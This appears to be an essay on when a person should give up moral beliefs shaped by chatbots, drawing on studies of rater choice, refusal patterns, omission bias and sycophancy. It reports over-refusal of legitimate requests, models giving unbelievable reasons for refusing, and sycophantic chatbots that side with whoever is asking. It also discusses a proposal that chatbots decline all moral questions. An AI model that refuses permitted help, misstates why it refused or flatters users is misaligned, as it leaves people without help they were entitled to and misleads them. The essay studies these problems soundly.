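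By this standard, the woman has no reason to give up her belief just because she doesn't know who the raters were. She would have a reason if she learned that they judged quarrels badly, or that other raters, whom she had no reason to consider worse, would have produced the opposite verdict. Vavova thinks the real Cohen was in a position like the second. He considered the two universities equally good, and since their students disagreed, one group had to be wrong.

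Vavova's principle does not show that the woman was justified in trusting the chatbot to begin with. If trusting an adviser requires some evidence that it is reliable, she needed that evidence before any question about raters arose.

Many users will only vaguely suspect that their chatbot's raters were unlike them. They may be in what Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls a gray case, in which learning about an influence on a belief causes worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that learning about the influence can still give a person a practical reason to act. For example, a user might put the same moral question to a chatbot from another country, whose raters were probably different.

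### Cheap raters and experienced raters

Suppose a company hired the cheapest raters it could find. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a January 2023 TIME report that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. How little someone charges has no bearing on what friends owe each other, so the company's method of selection is irrelevant to moral truth. That doesn't make the raters bad judges, since someone who earns $2 an hour may know perfectly well when it is wrong to reveal a secret. If the woman learns only that the raters were cheap, she has no independent reason to think the chatbot misjudged her.

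Low pay may, however, come with working conditions that do affect people's judgement. Raters who have to hurry might not read both answers to the end, and untrained raters might misunderstand what the company wants. Evidence of either problem would count against the chatbot's verdicts, but the debunker has to supply it.

A company that chose its raters by price would be lucky if they judged well, but it could find out whether they did. Korman gives the example of a teacher whose 30 students are all called Sam. She can believe this extraordinary coincidence if she reads it on the class roster. The company has no comparable list of moral truths, but it could check how its raters judge cases that hardly anybody disputes, such as lying to a friend to steal from her.

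This check assumes some moral knowledge, as any criticism of the raters must. Vavova argues against evolutionary debunkers that people who set aside all their moral beliefs can no longer tell whether they are likely to be wrong about morality. The woman doesn't face this problem, because she has to set aside only her belief about the quarrel and the arguments for that belief.

Now suppose the company hired raters whose own friends had spread their secrets. Their past helps explain the chatbot's verdicts, but it is not clearly an irrelevant influence, because it may have taught them to recognize a betrayal. Standpoint theorists, many of them feminist philosophers, argue that people in some social positions, especially disadvantaged ones, can understand certain matters better than others do. If they are right, we may have reason to trust a chatbot because of who its raters were.

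Ali and colleagues' results fit this view but do not establish it. Women found the answers about gender more toxic and more stereotyped than men did. They may have noticed problems that men missed, or they may have applied a stricter standard to the same problems, and there is no objective answer as to which standard is right. The results for ethnicity are harder to interpret. Ali and colleagues link the Black participants' higher ratings for emotional awareness to research suggesting that Black Americans often pay closer attention to emotional nuance. Yet GPT-4o-mini gave the models trained on those ratings lower scores for emotional awareness. Either its scores failed to capture something those raters had noticed, or the raters' closer attention did not produce a better model by its standards.

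Experience of a harm can also make people see it where it is absent. Suppose again that 60 of 100 people in the woman's position acted rightly. Ordinary raters would condemn 60% of the people who acted wrongly and 20% of those who acted rightly. Raters who have been betrayed themselves would condemn 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. If a chatbot simply reproduces its raters' verdicts, the results are:

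| Raters | Correct verdicts out of 100 | Share of people cleared who acted rightly | Share of people condemned who acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72 | 75% | 67% |
| With experience of betrayal | 72 | 90% | 60% |

The two chatbots are right equally often, but the woman has more reason to believe the experienced raters' chatbot if it clears her. She can then be 90% sure of her innocence, compared with 75% if the ordinary raters' chatbot clears her. If the experienced raters' chatbot condemns her, she has somewhat less reason to believe it than if the other chatbot did. The percentages are invented, but they show that one group can be better at recognizing a wrong without being better at judging quarrels overall.

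The standpoint reply can also help the debunker. If people who have been betrayed are better at recognizing betrayal, a chatbot whose raters included nobody like them will probably miss some cases. If it told a user that they had not betrayed anyone, the user would then have the independent reason for doubt that Vavova's principle requires.

### Representative raters

Recruiting a representative sample of the public is one response to worries about who the raters are. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes "pluralistic alignment", which aims to make models serve people with different values. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) adopts a version in which a model's answers should vary in the same proportions as a population's values. If 70% of people would clear the woman and 30% would blame her, the model should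 clear her in about 70% of conversations.

A model that did this perfectly would reflect people's opinions, whether or not they were true. In a country where most people thought that a husband may hit his wife, it would usually say that he may. It would also be a strange adviser for someone who asks only once. The woman would have a 70% chance of hearing that she was innocent, and luck, rather than what she had done, would determine which verdict she heard.

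The model could instead tell her that about 70% of people would clear her. This would be useful evidence if most people judge such cases well and independently. But if a prejudice is widespread, surveying more people only measures that prejudice more precisely.

Another kind of pluralistic alignment adapts the model to a particular culture or user. People would then hear the values they grew up with from their chatbot as well as from their parents. This may respect their culture, but it gives them no new reason to think those values are correct.

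It is still worth consulting a representative sample, because people who have to live with a technology arguably deserve a say in how it behaves, whether or not they are experts on ethics. But that makes the process fairer and doesn't necessarily make the raters' moral judgments better. A panel of hospice nurses would be highly unrepresentative, yet it might give better advice about caring for a dying parent than a cross-section of the public.

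Learning that a chatbot's raters were mostly young graduates undermines a belief that came from the chatbot only if there is also evidence that the people missing from the group would have judged the matter differently, and at least as well.

A varied group of raters can improve a model's accuracy if some notice things that others overlook, but this depends on how developers handle disagreements. Ali and colleagues compared several methods. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 24 points, training on the average rating for each answer by 23, following the majority by 16, and using only unanimous ratings by 4. The unanimous method may have done badly partly because it discards so much data. But averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per answer, and averaging still worked considerably better. The 8-point gap between using every rating and following the majority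 was more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. A company that recruits a diverse group and then follows the majority may therefore lose much of what it gained.

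## Refusal patterns and the bias towards saying no

If the chatbot had refused beforehand to discuss whether the woman could tell her colleague about the divorce, she might have taken the refusal to mean that telling would be wrong. Even if she hadn't, she would have missed any arguments for telling, such as that the colleague was about to invite both spouses to dinner. The refusal might also have depended on her wording. If she had asked how to stop her colleague from sending that invitation, the chatbot might have helped her break the news.

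Researchers know a good deal about when chatbots refuse, but very little about what people conclude when they do.

### What chatbots refuse

In the summer of 2025, Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked models every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, and recorded the refusals (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025).

| Model | Refusals, all pages | Refusals, topics sensitive in China |
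|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |

DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". GPT-4.1 refused pages about American politicians most often. Its stated reasons were not always believable. It gave length as one reason for declining to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs, although it repeated longer pages on more than 380 occasions.

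Some refusal patterns changed without any announcement. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages on abortion, citing dangerous procedural details, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill allowing people to sue distributors of abortion medication. Dai and colleagues can only speculate about a connection. GPT-4.1 began refusing similar pages a few days later. It refused all 100 times the researchers asked it to repeat "History of abortion", which suggests that its refusals, at least, were not random noise.

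These figures come from requests to copy encyclopedia articles, so they are a better guide to which subjects trigger refusals than to how often people seeking moral advice are refused. Outright refusals of ordinary questions seem to be getting rarer. *HealMed* (2026) reports that GPT-4o declined 0.44% of medical questions across nine languages, and the later GPT-5.4 only 0.06%. GPT-4o's rate was zero in English but 2% in Zulu. However, Dai and colleagues also found that newer models such as GPT-5 altered or left out passages while appearing to comply, so users may not know that something is missing, as they would after an open refusal.

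Whether a model refuses can depend more on its developer than on the request. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested many models on identical biology prompts and found refusal rates ranging from 0.6% to 94.9%.

Small changes to a request can also affect how often a model refuses, at least in small models. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested models on harmless texts that look harmful, with and without a prefix mentioning a supreme court. The prefix raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of texts on sexual topics from 9% to 56% in French and from 6% to 59% in German. Courts have better reasons than most to discuss such texts, so the prefix should, if anything, have made refusal less likely. It had a much stronger effect on Apertus in French than in German, while Qwen 3 hardly ever refused in either language. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B declined the same political questions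 more often when the user's biography suggested they were conservative. Its refusal rate varied by 13 percentage points with the user's ideology and by 17 with their race.

### What people conclude from a refusal

Many refusals sound like verdicts on the request. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the reasons for refusing. In 70% of refusals, the model presented the request as harmful, improper or illegal. Only 6% cited the company's rules, and 23% gave no reason. The tone has also hardened. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologized in over 90% of refusals in early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026.

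There seems to be no experiment on whether a language model's refusal makes people think an act is wrong. Li and colleagues did not test how users react, and other studies measure different things. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from a site where people choose the better of two answers, and found that they were less likely to choose an answer that refused on ethical grounds. People might dislike such a refusal because they reject its moral message, or because they accept it and feel rebuked. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, found that 599 participants did not consider a system's other answers more accurate when it sometimes declined for lack of information. The participants evidently did not take refusals as a sign that the system was careful, but the questions were factual rather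 than moral.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate replies for qualities such as appropriateness and helpfulness. Among replies that withheld an answer, people minded vague, general ones that never mentioned refusing the least. These more than halved negative reactions compared with flat refusals. But they also make it hardest to notice that the chatbot has left something out.

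The closest precedent comes from research on robots. If someone tells a robot to break a window in a room with two windows, many robots will automatically ask which one before checking whether breaking windows is wrong. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, argued that such robots could affect human morality because people naturally treat robots as moral agents. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2020) cited earlier research showing that these questions can mislead people about the robot's moral dispositions and weaken their own application of a moral norm in that situation. They proposed that the robot morally assess every possible meaning of the command before replying.

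So people can draw moral conclusions from a machine's reply even if the reply makes no moral claim. But in these studies people took a failure to refuse as a sign of permission, and they might not take a refusal as condemnation. A robot in the room may also influence people differently from text on a screen.

Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that a robot should refuse more bluntly when the wrong is more serious. Language models don't consistently follow this rule. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals concerning suicide and self-harm condemned the request, and that the models' most judgemental language was not in their replies about sexual and violent crimes. Anyone who judged how wrong an act was by the tone of the refusal could be badly misled.

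### How much a refusal is worth

Even if we don't know what people infer from a refusal, we can ask what they should infer. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 model versions on 1,290 invented requests for help breaking a rule. Some of the rules were fair, but in the other requests the user had a good reason to break the rule, for instance because it was unjust, absurd, or imposed by someone with no authority to do so. One user was a journalist trying to get round an authoritarian government's censorship. The models failed to help with 95.8% of requests to break fair rules and 75.4% of the rest.

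Suppose that users make 200 requests for help breaking a rule, and that the rule is fair in half of them and the user has good reason to break it in the other half. The models would refuse about 96 of the requests to break fair rules and 75 of the justified requests, so a refusal should raise a user's confidence that the rule is fair only from 50% to 56%. Help is much stronger evidence. The models would help with about 25 of the justified requests and 4 of the requests to break fair rules, so help should make a user about 85% confident that breaking the rule is justified. Grok-4 helped with 58% of justified requests but also with 33.5% of requests to break fair rules, so its help should raise that confidence to only 63%.

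Pattison and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it doesn't explain how to break the rule, even if it offers sympathy, general information or legal alternatives. An automatic grader classified more than half of the refusals of justified requests as discussing whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, although human checkers thought it had overcounted. If a chatbot tells a tenant that her landlord's policy looks discriminatory but won't help her evade it, it has still made a moral judgement in her favour, and she would be wrong to take the refusal as a defence of the policy.

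Some requests also needed dangerous information, which would be a separate reason to refuse. But the models also refused 59.6% of the justified requests that didn't need it.

Pattison and colleagues worry most that refusals will deprive people of advice on getting round bad rules. People used to share this advice in public forums, where others could find it later. If they now ask chatbots in private and the chatbots decline, that public record will stop growing. This is plausible, but the study measured models' replies, not what people know or believe about the rules they live under.

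### Two ways of favouring "no"

Chatbots can also lean towards "no" when they do answer. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), published in the journal PNAS, reports four studies that found two biases. Dolan (2025) describes the studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. To illustrate the biases, suppose the woman's friend doesn't yet know who revealed the divorce, and the woman is wondering whether to confess.

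| Chatbot | "Should I tell her it was me?" | "Should I keep it from her?" |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers inaction | No | Yes |
| Prefers the answer "no" | No | No |

When a user is deciding whether to speak up, a chatbot with omission bias, a preference for inaction, advises her to keep quiet however she words the question. A chatbot biased towards answering "no" advises her to keep quiet if she asks "Should I speak up?" but to speak up if she asks "Should I keep quiet?"

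In the first study, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 answered the same questions as 285 Americans. In 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow an assisted suicide or report wrongdoing, the models favoured inaction more than people did. They were also more altruistic than people in nine other cases where self-interest conflicted with the common good.

For the second study, Cheung and colleagues rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent versions and recruited 474 more people. The models again favoured inaction and also favoured answering "no", while people's answers stayed fairly stable across the versions. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheung and colleagues listed GPT-4o as an exception to the preference for "no". The third study used everyday conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum also used in the research on sycophancy. The models showed both biases when judging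 these conflicts, and people showed neither.

Many deontologists think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which might justify a preference for inaction. But this doesn't explain why the models preferred inaction even when acting would have broken no moral rule. No moral theory can justify answering "no" to both of the woman's questions.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured omission bias with 218 pairs of cases. In one pair, your car has hit a deer, which lies in agony, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, your friend is waiting for your word, and the question is whether you will ask them to kill the deer. In the second, your friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will intervene. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second. The share of pairs in which a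 model answered "no" twice ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for a small Gemma model, and was lower for larger models than for smaller ones of the same family. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was not especially consistent, because it answered "yes" twice in 23% of pairs.

These results are weaker evidence of error than a contradiction would be. A person might reasonably think that she shouldn't order a killing and also shouldn't stop a friend who knows what he is doing. "No" always means doing nothing in this test, so the test can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Lee and colleagues also selected cases on which models playing five kinds of moral philosopher had disagreed. The average rate of double "no"s was about 30% on those cases, but 17% on a random sample of all the cases they had written.

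Lee and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by changing the instructions they gave models. Telling models to reason before answering, or to state a moral principle first, made double "no"s less common, but telling them to give a provisional answer and then argue against it had the opposite effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has produced a hasty "no", the reasoning that follows may only rationalize it.

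### The framing problem in the adviser

Sinnott-Armstrong's problem arises here in the model giving the advice. Someone who defers to it can end up with a belief that depends on wording, even if wording has little effect on her own judgement. Wording seems to have had little effect on most participants in Cheung and colleagues' studies, so relying on a model's advice would have made their judgements less stable.

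The woman can test the chatbot by asking it both questions. If she has asked only one, she should still give less weight to a "no" than to a "yes", because a chatbot that favours "no" will sometimes say it without good reason. This applies whichever course of action the "no" opposes.

Other trivial features affect models' answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences did not hold up. This sensitivity is also a reason not to treat the exact size of any bias as a fixed property of a model.

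In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the version tuned for use as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong biases towards inaction and "no". Maier attributes them to training based on what the company and its users considered good behaviour in a chatbot. If that is right, the cause is off-track in a simple sense, because people who rate one answer at a time can't see that it contradicts the answer to a reworded question.

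The comparison covers one family of models. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might make it more likely to answer "no" to moral questions in general, but the study doesn't isolate that stage from the rest of chatbot training. The models were also from 2024, but Lee and colleagues tested five more recent ones and again found more double "no"s on their selected cases than on random ones, so the bias has not disappeared.

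Maier told Dolan that nobody had yet tested whether these biases sway users. There is some indirect evidence that they could, since participants in a study by Krügel and colleagues followed the contradictory answers ChatGPT gave to reworded trolley questions.

### Refusals that follow harm

Until someone shows that refusals change moral beliefs, a debunking argument about refusals lacks its causal premise. But we can still ask how good a reason someone would have if they came to think an act wrong because a chatbot refused to discuss it.

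Whether a refusal supports the belief that a request was wrong depends on what triggered it. A refusal triggered by a keyword, a mention of a court or a sign that the user was conservative gives no support, because a morally irrelevant change would have removed it. A refusal over legal risk gives little support either. GPT-5 declined to repeat the Wikipedia page on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against powerful men, because the allegations could be defamatory. But it isn't wrong for a user to discuss an accusation just because a company might get sued for repeating it.

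Likely harm, by contrast, usually bears on what is right. The models Li and colleagues tested refused 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialized advice, such as medical or legal help. This suggests that refusals at least roughly follow the seriousness of the harm.

Yet a refusal can be right and still be weak evidence about a particular user's conduct. A model seldom has enough information to determine why someone is asking. Zheng and colleagues wrote requests that fitted both an innocent and a harmful motive. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a book or from someone who wanted to insult people. Suppose that 5 in every 100 people who send a certain request would use the answer to do serious harm. Refusing all 100 might be right, even though 95 of them were doing nothing wrong. Likewise, when the woman asks about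 a friend's private life, the model might refuse because of a rule that protects people from stalkers.

If the refusal reminds her that her friend spoke in confidence, that is still a good reason, even if the word "divorce" triggered the refusal.

Kahane's schema is harder to apply to withheld arguments, because a refusal does not produce the belief that it leaves unchallenged. A DeepSeek user who approves of China's treatment of the Uyghurs probably formed that view elsewhere. But if he has been relying on DeepSeek and learns that it would have withheld a good case against his view, he can no longer reason that there probably isn't one because he has never come across it.

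### Whether chatbots should decline moral questions

Krügel and colleagues argue that developers should design chatbots to decline any question that requires a moral stance, because chatbots are not moral agents. Ideally the chatbot would give arguments on both sides, along with a caveat. They acknowledge that a chatbot can easily learn to recognize the trolley problem but will miss some everyday moral questions, which are varied and subtle, and that a naive user won't notice. Users can also get round the restriction. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* reports that ChatGPT and Claude sometimes declined dilemmas, saying that an AI has no moral preferences, but answered after the researchers asked them to choose one of the options.

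When a chatbot declines to give moral advice, people can't defer to it. This makes their verdicts more accurate only if its advice would have been worse than their own judgement. The proposal that chatbots should decline therefore makes sense for the inconsistent ChatGPT of 2022, but it would be a poor rule for a chatbot that judged quarrels well.

Declining is not neutral either. Nobody wants a chatbot to decline to say whether it is wrong to beat a child for fun, so developers have to make a moral judgement about which questions are open enough to decline, and users could learn that judgement from the pattern of refusals. Declining also leaves people with whatever they were already inclined to think or do. If the woman was leaning towards keeping quiet about her part in the affair, declining to answer her may have the same result as advising her to keep quiet.

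She may not ask a moral question at all. She could ask for a message telling her friend that she had only been concerned, and the chatbot could write a persuasive one without stating its own view. A rule against giving moral verdicts would not prevent this, even though the message supports her side as surely as a verdict in her favor would.

Giving both sides is closer to neutral, as long as the chatbot doesn't choose the considerations to suit her. It could also ask her whether the friend had wanted the divorce kept secret, which matters on almost any view of who was at fault. But if she had not yet told her colleague, she might wrongly take even that question as a sign that going ahead was acceptable, like the people who heard a robot ask which window to break.

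## What a successful debunking removes and what it leaves

The woman may later have reason to doubt a belief she got from a flattering verdict, from friends who repeated that verdict, or from a refusal that sounded like blame. How much of the belief she should give up depends on what she thought before and what else supports it now.

### How far confidence should fall

Yeo, in *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, treats an intuition like a positive result on a medical test. Let *p* be someone's confidence in a moral claim before she takes her intuition into account. Let *t* be the chance that she would have the intuition if the claim were true, and *f* the chance that she would have it if the claim were false. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should then become:

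*tp* / [*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

A debunking argument gives her a reason to revise *t* or *f*. These are Yeo's examples for someone who starts at 50%, with 0.5 chosen here for the case where *t* and *f* are equal:

| What she thinks of her intuition | *t* | *f* | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a good guide | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| She could easily have lacked it if the claim were true | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
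| She could easily have had it if the claim were false | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |
| It has no connection with the truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| It tends to be wrong | 0.3 | 0.8 | 27% |

Raising *f*, the rate at which the chatbot clears guilty people, by 0.4 lowers the woman's confidence by 26 points, while lowering *t*, the rate at which it clears innocent people, by 0.4 lowers it by only 7. So once the chatbot has cleared her, she should worry more if she learns that it often clears guilty people than if she learns that it often fails to clear innocent ones.

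Debunking an intuition supports the opposite belief only if the intuition tends to be wrong. Yeo's example is an evil demon who knows all about morality and gives people false intuitions. A chatbot would be similar if it cleared guilty people more often than innocent ones, but nothing in the research on sycophancy suggests that it does. If its influence has no connection to the truth, debunking the intuition just returns the user to whatever view she had before.

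The woman may still have started with the opposite belief. Suppose she was only 40% sure before the chat that she was in the right, and mistook the chatbot for the candid friend who affirms 80% of right acts and 30% of wrong ones. The chatbot's approval would have raised her confidence to 64%. When she learns that it approves of what everybody does, she should go back to 40%. She then loses her belief that she was in the right and thinks she probably wronged her friend. But her reason for thinking so is whatever troubled her that evening, and the discovery about the chatbot adds nothing to it. If she had started at 60%, she could go on thinking that she was probably in the right.

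If she learns instead that her eleven friends all copied one chatbot, she loses most of the support their agreement seemed to provide, but she keeps any reasons of her own.

Yeo also points out that a debunking argument should lower the confidence only of people who gave the intuition too much weight. Someone who had trusted it less than it deserved should become more confident when she hears the debunker's figures.

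### Whether the doubt spreads to every moral belief

Kahane warned that arguments against some moral intuitions tend to apply to the rest. If an evolutionary origin discredits deontological intuitions, for example, it also casts doubt on the belief that suffering is bad, on which consequentialists rely. Debunkers who distrust whatever evolution produced may have no moral beliefs left to argue from.

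The influence of chatbots is easier to isolate than that of evolution. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when most of its present users already had firm views on lying, loyalty and promises. Researchers have no control group for evolution, but Krügel and colleagues could give similar people opposite advice and compare their verdicts. The woman can also compare what she thinks now with what she thought before the chat, or with what she said years ago about somebody else who let a secret slip.

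Her earlier judgement isn't better just because it came first. She may have been making excuses for herself before she opened the chatbot. By comparing the two judgements, she learns only what the chatbot changed, and she then has to ask whether there was a good reason for the change.

She does not have to trace the causes back past the chatbot. Yeo accepts the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill's argument that once we know how reliable the immediate cause of a belief is, learning about its earlier causes gives us no further reason to trust or distrust it. If the woman knew how often the chatbot clears innocent people and how often it clears guilty ones, it would not matter whether those rates resulted from its raters, the thumbs-up button or the text it learned from. Doubt about these earlier causes matters only while she doesn't know the rates.

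This defence will weaken with time. A person who has asked chatbots for advice about her quarrels since childhood may have no earlier judgements to go back to, and people who never use chatbots will have friends who do. Doubt about chatbots could then spread much further through her moral beliefs. That doubt would still need evidence that the advice was bad, because having one's moral beliefs shaped by a chatbot is no worse in itself than having them shaped by parents.

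### Rini's regress

Greene needed a moral premise to call personal force irrelevant, as Berker insisted, and that premise has causes too. In 2016 the philosopher Regina Rini turned this into a general objection to debunking. Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, sets it out using an experiment by Liao and colleagues, who found that people's verdicts on the loop case depend on which trolley case they have read before it. The regress runs as follows:

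1. To call these verdicts unreliable, the debunker assumes that the order of presentation can't change what is right.
2. According to Rini, this assumption rests on judgements about particular acts. We refuse to accept, for example, that an act is wrong when we read about it first and permissible when we read about it second.
3. If those judgements resemble the discredited ones, the debunker has reason to doubt them as well.
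4. To remove that doubt, she has to show that they came from a process that tracks moral truth, and she can do this only by relying on further moral judgements.
5. The further judgements need the same check, and so on without end, so she never establishes her conclusion.

Chatbots might seem to make the problem worse, because someone who has consulted one for years may have learned from it the standards she would use to judge its advice.

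One of Yeo's replies is that some debunking arguments need no moral judgement. O'Neill, for example, argues that we shouldn't trust sympathy, because people are bad at telling who is in pain. They attribute less pain to outsiders, and some even take risks to protect robots. The woman can make this kind of argument too, because her chatbot made a claim about her friend's state of mind without ever hearing from the friend. It told her that the friend was probably taking the strain of the divorce out on her.

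Yeo also doubts that the debunker's assumption rests on judgements about particular acts. People become less sure of a generalization such as "only pleasure is valuable" when they find a counterexample, but when verdicts change with the order of presentation, they reject the verdicts rather than doubt that order is irrelevant. This suggests that they regard the irrelevance of order as part of what morality is.

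Rini compares the debunker to somebody testing whether a cat can recognize spiders, who has to recognize spiders herself. In Yeo's version, one box holds a spider and another holds a ball of dust, and the observer can't see into either. Over many trials, the cat pounces on each about half the time. If it always pounces on what it takes to be a spider, and nobody swaps the boxes, the observer can tell that it is bad at spotting spiders. A chatbot that blames the absent party in every quarrel is similarly bad at judging blame, and we can tell this without deciding who was to blame in any of them.

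The debunker's own judgements only have to be free of the flaw she is complaining about, and experimenters have found some judgements that are. In a study that Yeo cites, for instance, verdicts on the footbridge case did not change with the order in which cases were presented. The woman needs the principle that who is asking makes no difference to who was right. That principle is much older than chatbots, and she is unlikely to have learned it from a program that sided with whoever was typing.

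Even if the doubt does return to the debunker's principle, it may be much weaker by then. Suppose that some new reason strengthens the principle by 10 points. Each point takes half a point from the judgements she is attacking, and each point they lose takes 0.7 from the similar judgements that support her principle. If the principle loses as much as those supporting judgements do, it falls by 10 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 3.5 points and keeps the other 6.5. The figures 0.5 and 0.7 are Yeo's illustrations. The doubt would cancel the argument only if it passed through every step at full strength.

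A debunking doesn't require a debunker who wins a debate. The woman believes both that she is innocent and that a flatterer's word is worthless, and she has to adjust one of those beliefs. In a comparison Yeo borrows from Vavova, an optometrist has to use her own eyes to test other people's, and nobody concludes that she should stop. But the patient may ignore the result if the optometrist was drunk during the test. Yeo tentatively proposes that a debunking works when the judgements it relies on are better justified than the ones it attacks, and are also justified enough in absolute terms.

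Rini allows for this in Marshall's interview *Moral Disturbances*, where she says that science can identify good moral reasoning when people already agree on what counts as good, but is of little use when they don't. Nearly everybody agrees that an adviser shouldn't favour whoever is asking, so the regress barely weakens the argument from sycophancy. It weakens arguments more when the standard is disputed, as with a model's preference for inaction or the claim that one group of raters judges better than another. Chatbots could also affect these standards. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the endorsing chatbot fair, and people who repeatedly encounter that kind of fairness may come to expect it.

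### The human baseline

A defender of chatbots can fairly ask why anyone should single them out, since friends flatter us too, advertisers slant what they tell us, and a priest may discourage questions that a chatbot would answer. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) also mention the "yes-men" who surround powerful people, and pairs of teenagers who make each other more anxious by endorsing each other's worst thoughts.

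The comparison with people fails as a defence of the woman's belief. If her priest would also have cleared her whatever she had done, his word was no better evidence than the chatbot's, and she should discount both. The comparison is relevant, though, to whether chatbots leave their users with worse moral judgements than they would otherwise have had.

The evidence suggests that chatbots differ from human advisers more in what they say than in how readily people believe them. In the trolley experiments, people followed a supposed moral adviser at least as readily as they followed ChatGPT. But models take the user's side far more often than people do, and lean more towards inaction and the answer "no". However, Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot brought opposed choices slightly closer together, which a friend who always takes your side would be unlikely to do.

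A friend may also know the other person in the quarrel, and a second friend will have different blind spots. People usually know that an advertiser wants their money. But chatbots are easier to test, because researchers can give a model the same thousand quarrels from both sides and count its mistakes. They can't do this with a human adviser such as a priest. This makes chatbots easier to debunk, and would make a good one easier to vindicate. The lack of such figures for our friends is not evidence that they judge well.

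### What an affected person can do

The woman needs some evidence that the chatbot influenced her in particular, and she can't rely on noticing it, since people often deny the influence of advice they have followed. But she can use the average effects found in experiments, much as a driver can accept that two drinks slow her reactions without feeling slower. She also has the transcript, where her first message records what she thought before the chatbot replied. If she wrote that she felt awful about what she had done, and she now finds her innocence obvious, something changed her mind.

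Knowing about sycophancy may not be enough to protect a user. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a simulated user who reasons perfectly about a question with two possible answers. She starts out 50% confident in each answer. In each of 100 rounds, she names the answer she favours, choosing at random in proportion to her confidence. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π it reports whatever best supports the answer she just named, true or false. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it honestly. The researchers counted how often she became 99% sure of the wrong answer.

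A naive user, who assumes every report is honest, ends up there half the time when π is 1. An informed user knows how the chatbot works and estimates π from its replies. She goes wrong much less often, but still significantly more often than with an honest chatbot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that, the flattery is frequent enough for her to detect. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence helps the naive user. But the informed user finds a truthful flatterer harder to detect than a lying one, and her risk stays above the baseline whenever π is 0.2 or higher.

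The informed user's risk is still small. She reasons correctly from a correct picture of the chatbot, so when she becomes 99% sure, she is wrong at most about one time in a hundred. Averaged over all the values of π she considers possible, she therefore becomes 99% sure of the wrong answer at most about 1% of the time. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at this scale, quoting OpenAI's Sam Altman that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. The model supports warnings more than the paper's emphasis suggests, as long as people use the warning as well as the simulated user does.

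*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write short essays with a program that suggested how to continue. In the first, with 1,485 people, the suggestions favoured standardized tests in schools. People who received them ended up nearly half a point closer to the program's view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions.

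The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded everybody's opinion weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person moved. People who wrote with the slanted program moved towards its side, while the control group did not. Warning some participants about the slant before they began, or telling others straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Most of those who saw the suggestions thought the program reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had affected their thinking.

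Williams-Ceci and colleagues, like Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, chose the slant themselves and measured only short-term effects. They also don't know why writing changes minds. People may bring their opinions into line with what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or remember one side's points more easily. Any of these could affect the woman if she lets a chatbot draft a message explaining to her friend that she had only been concerned.

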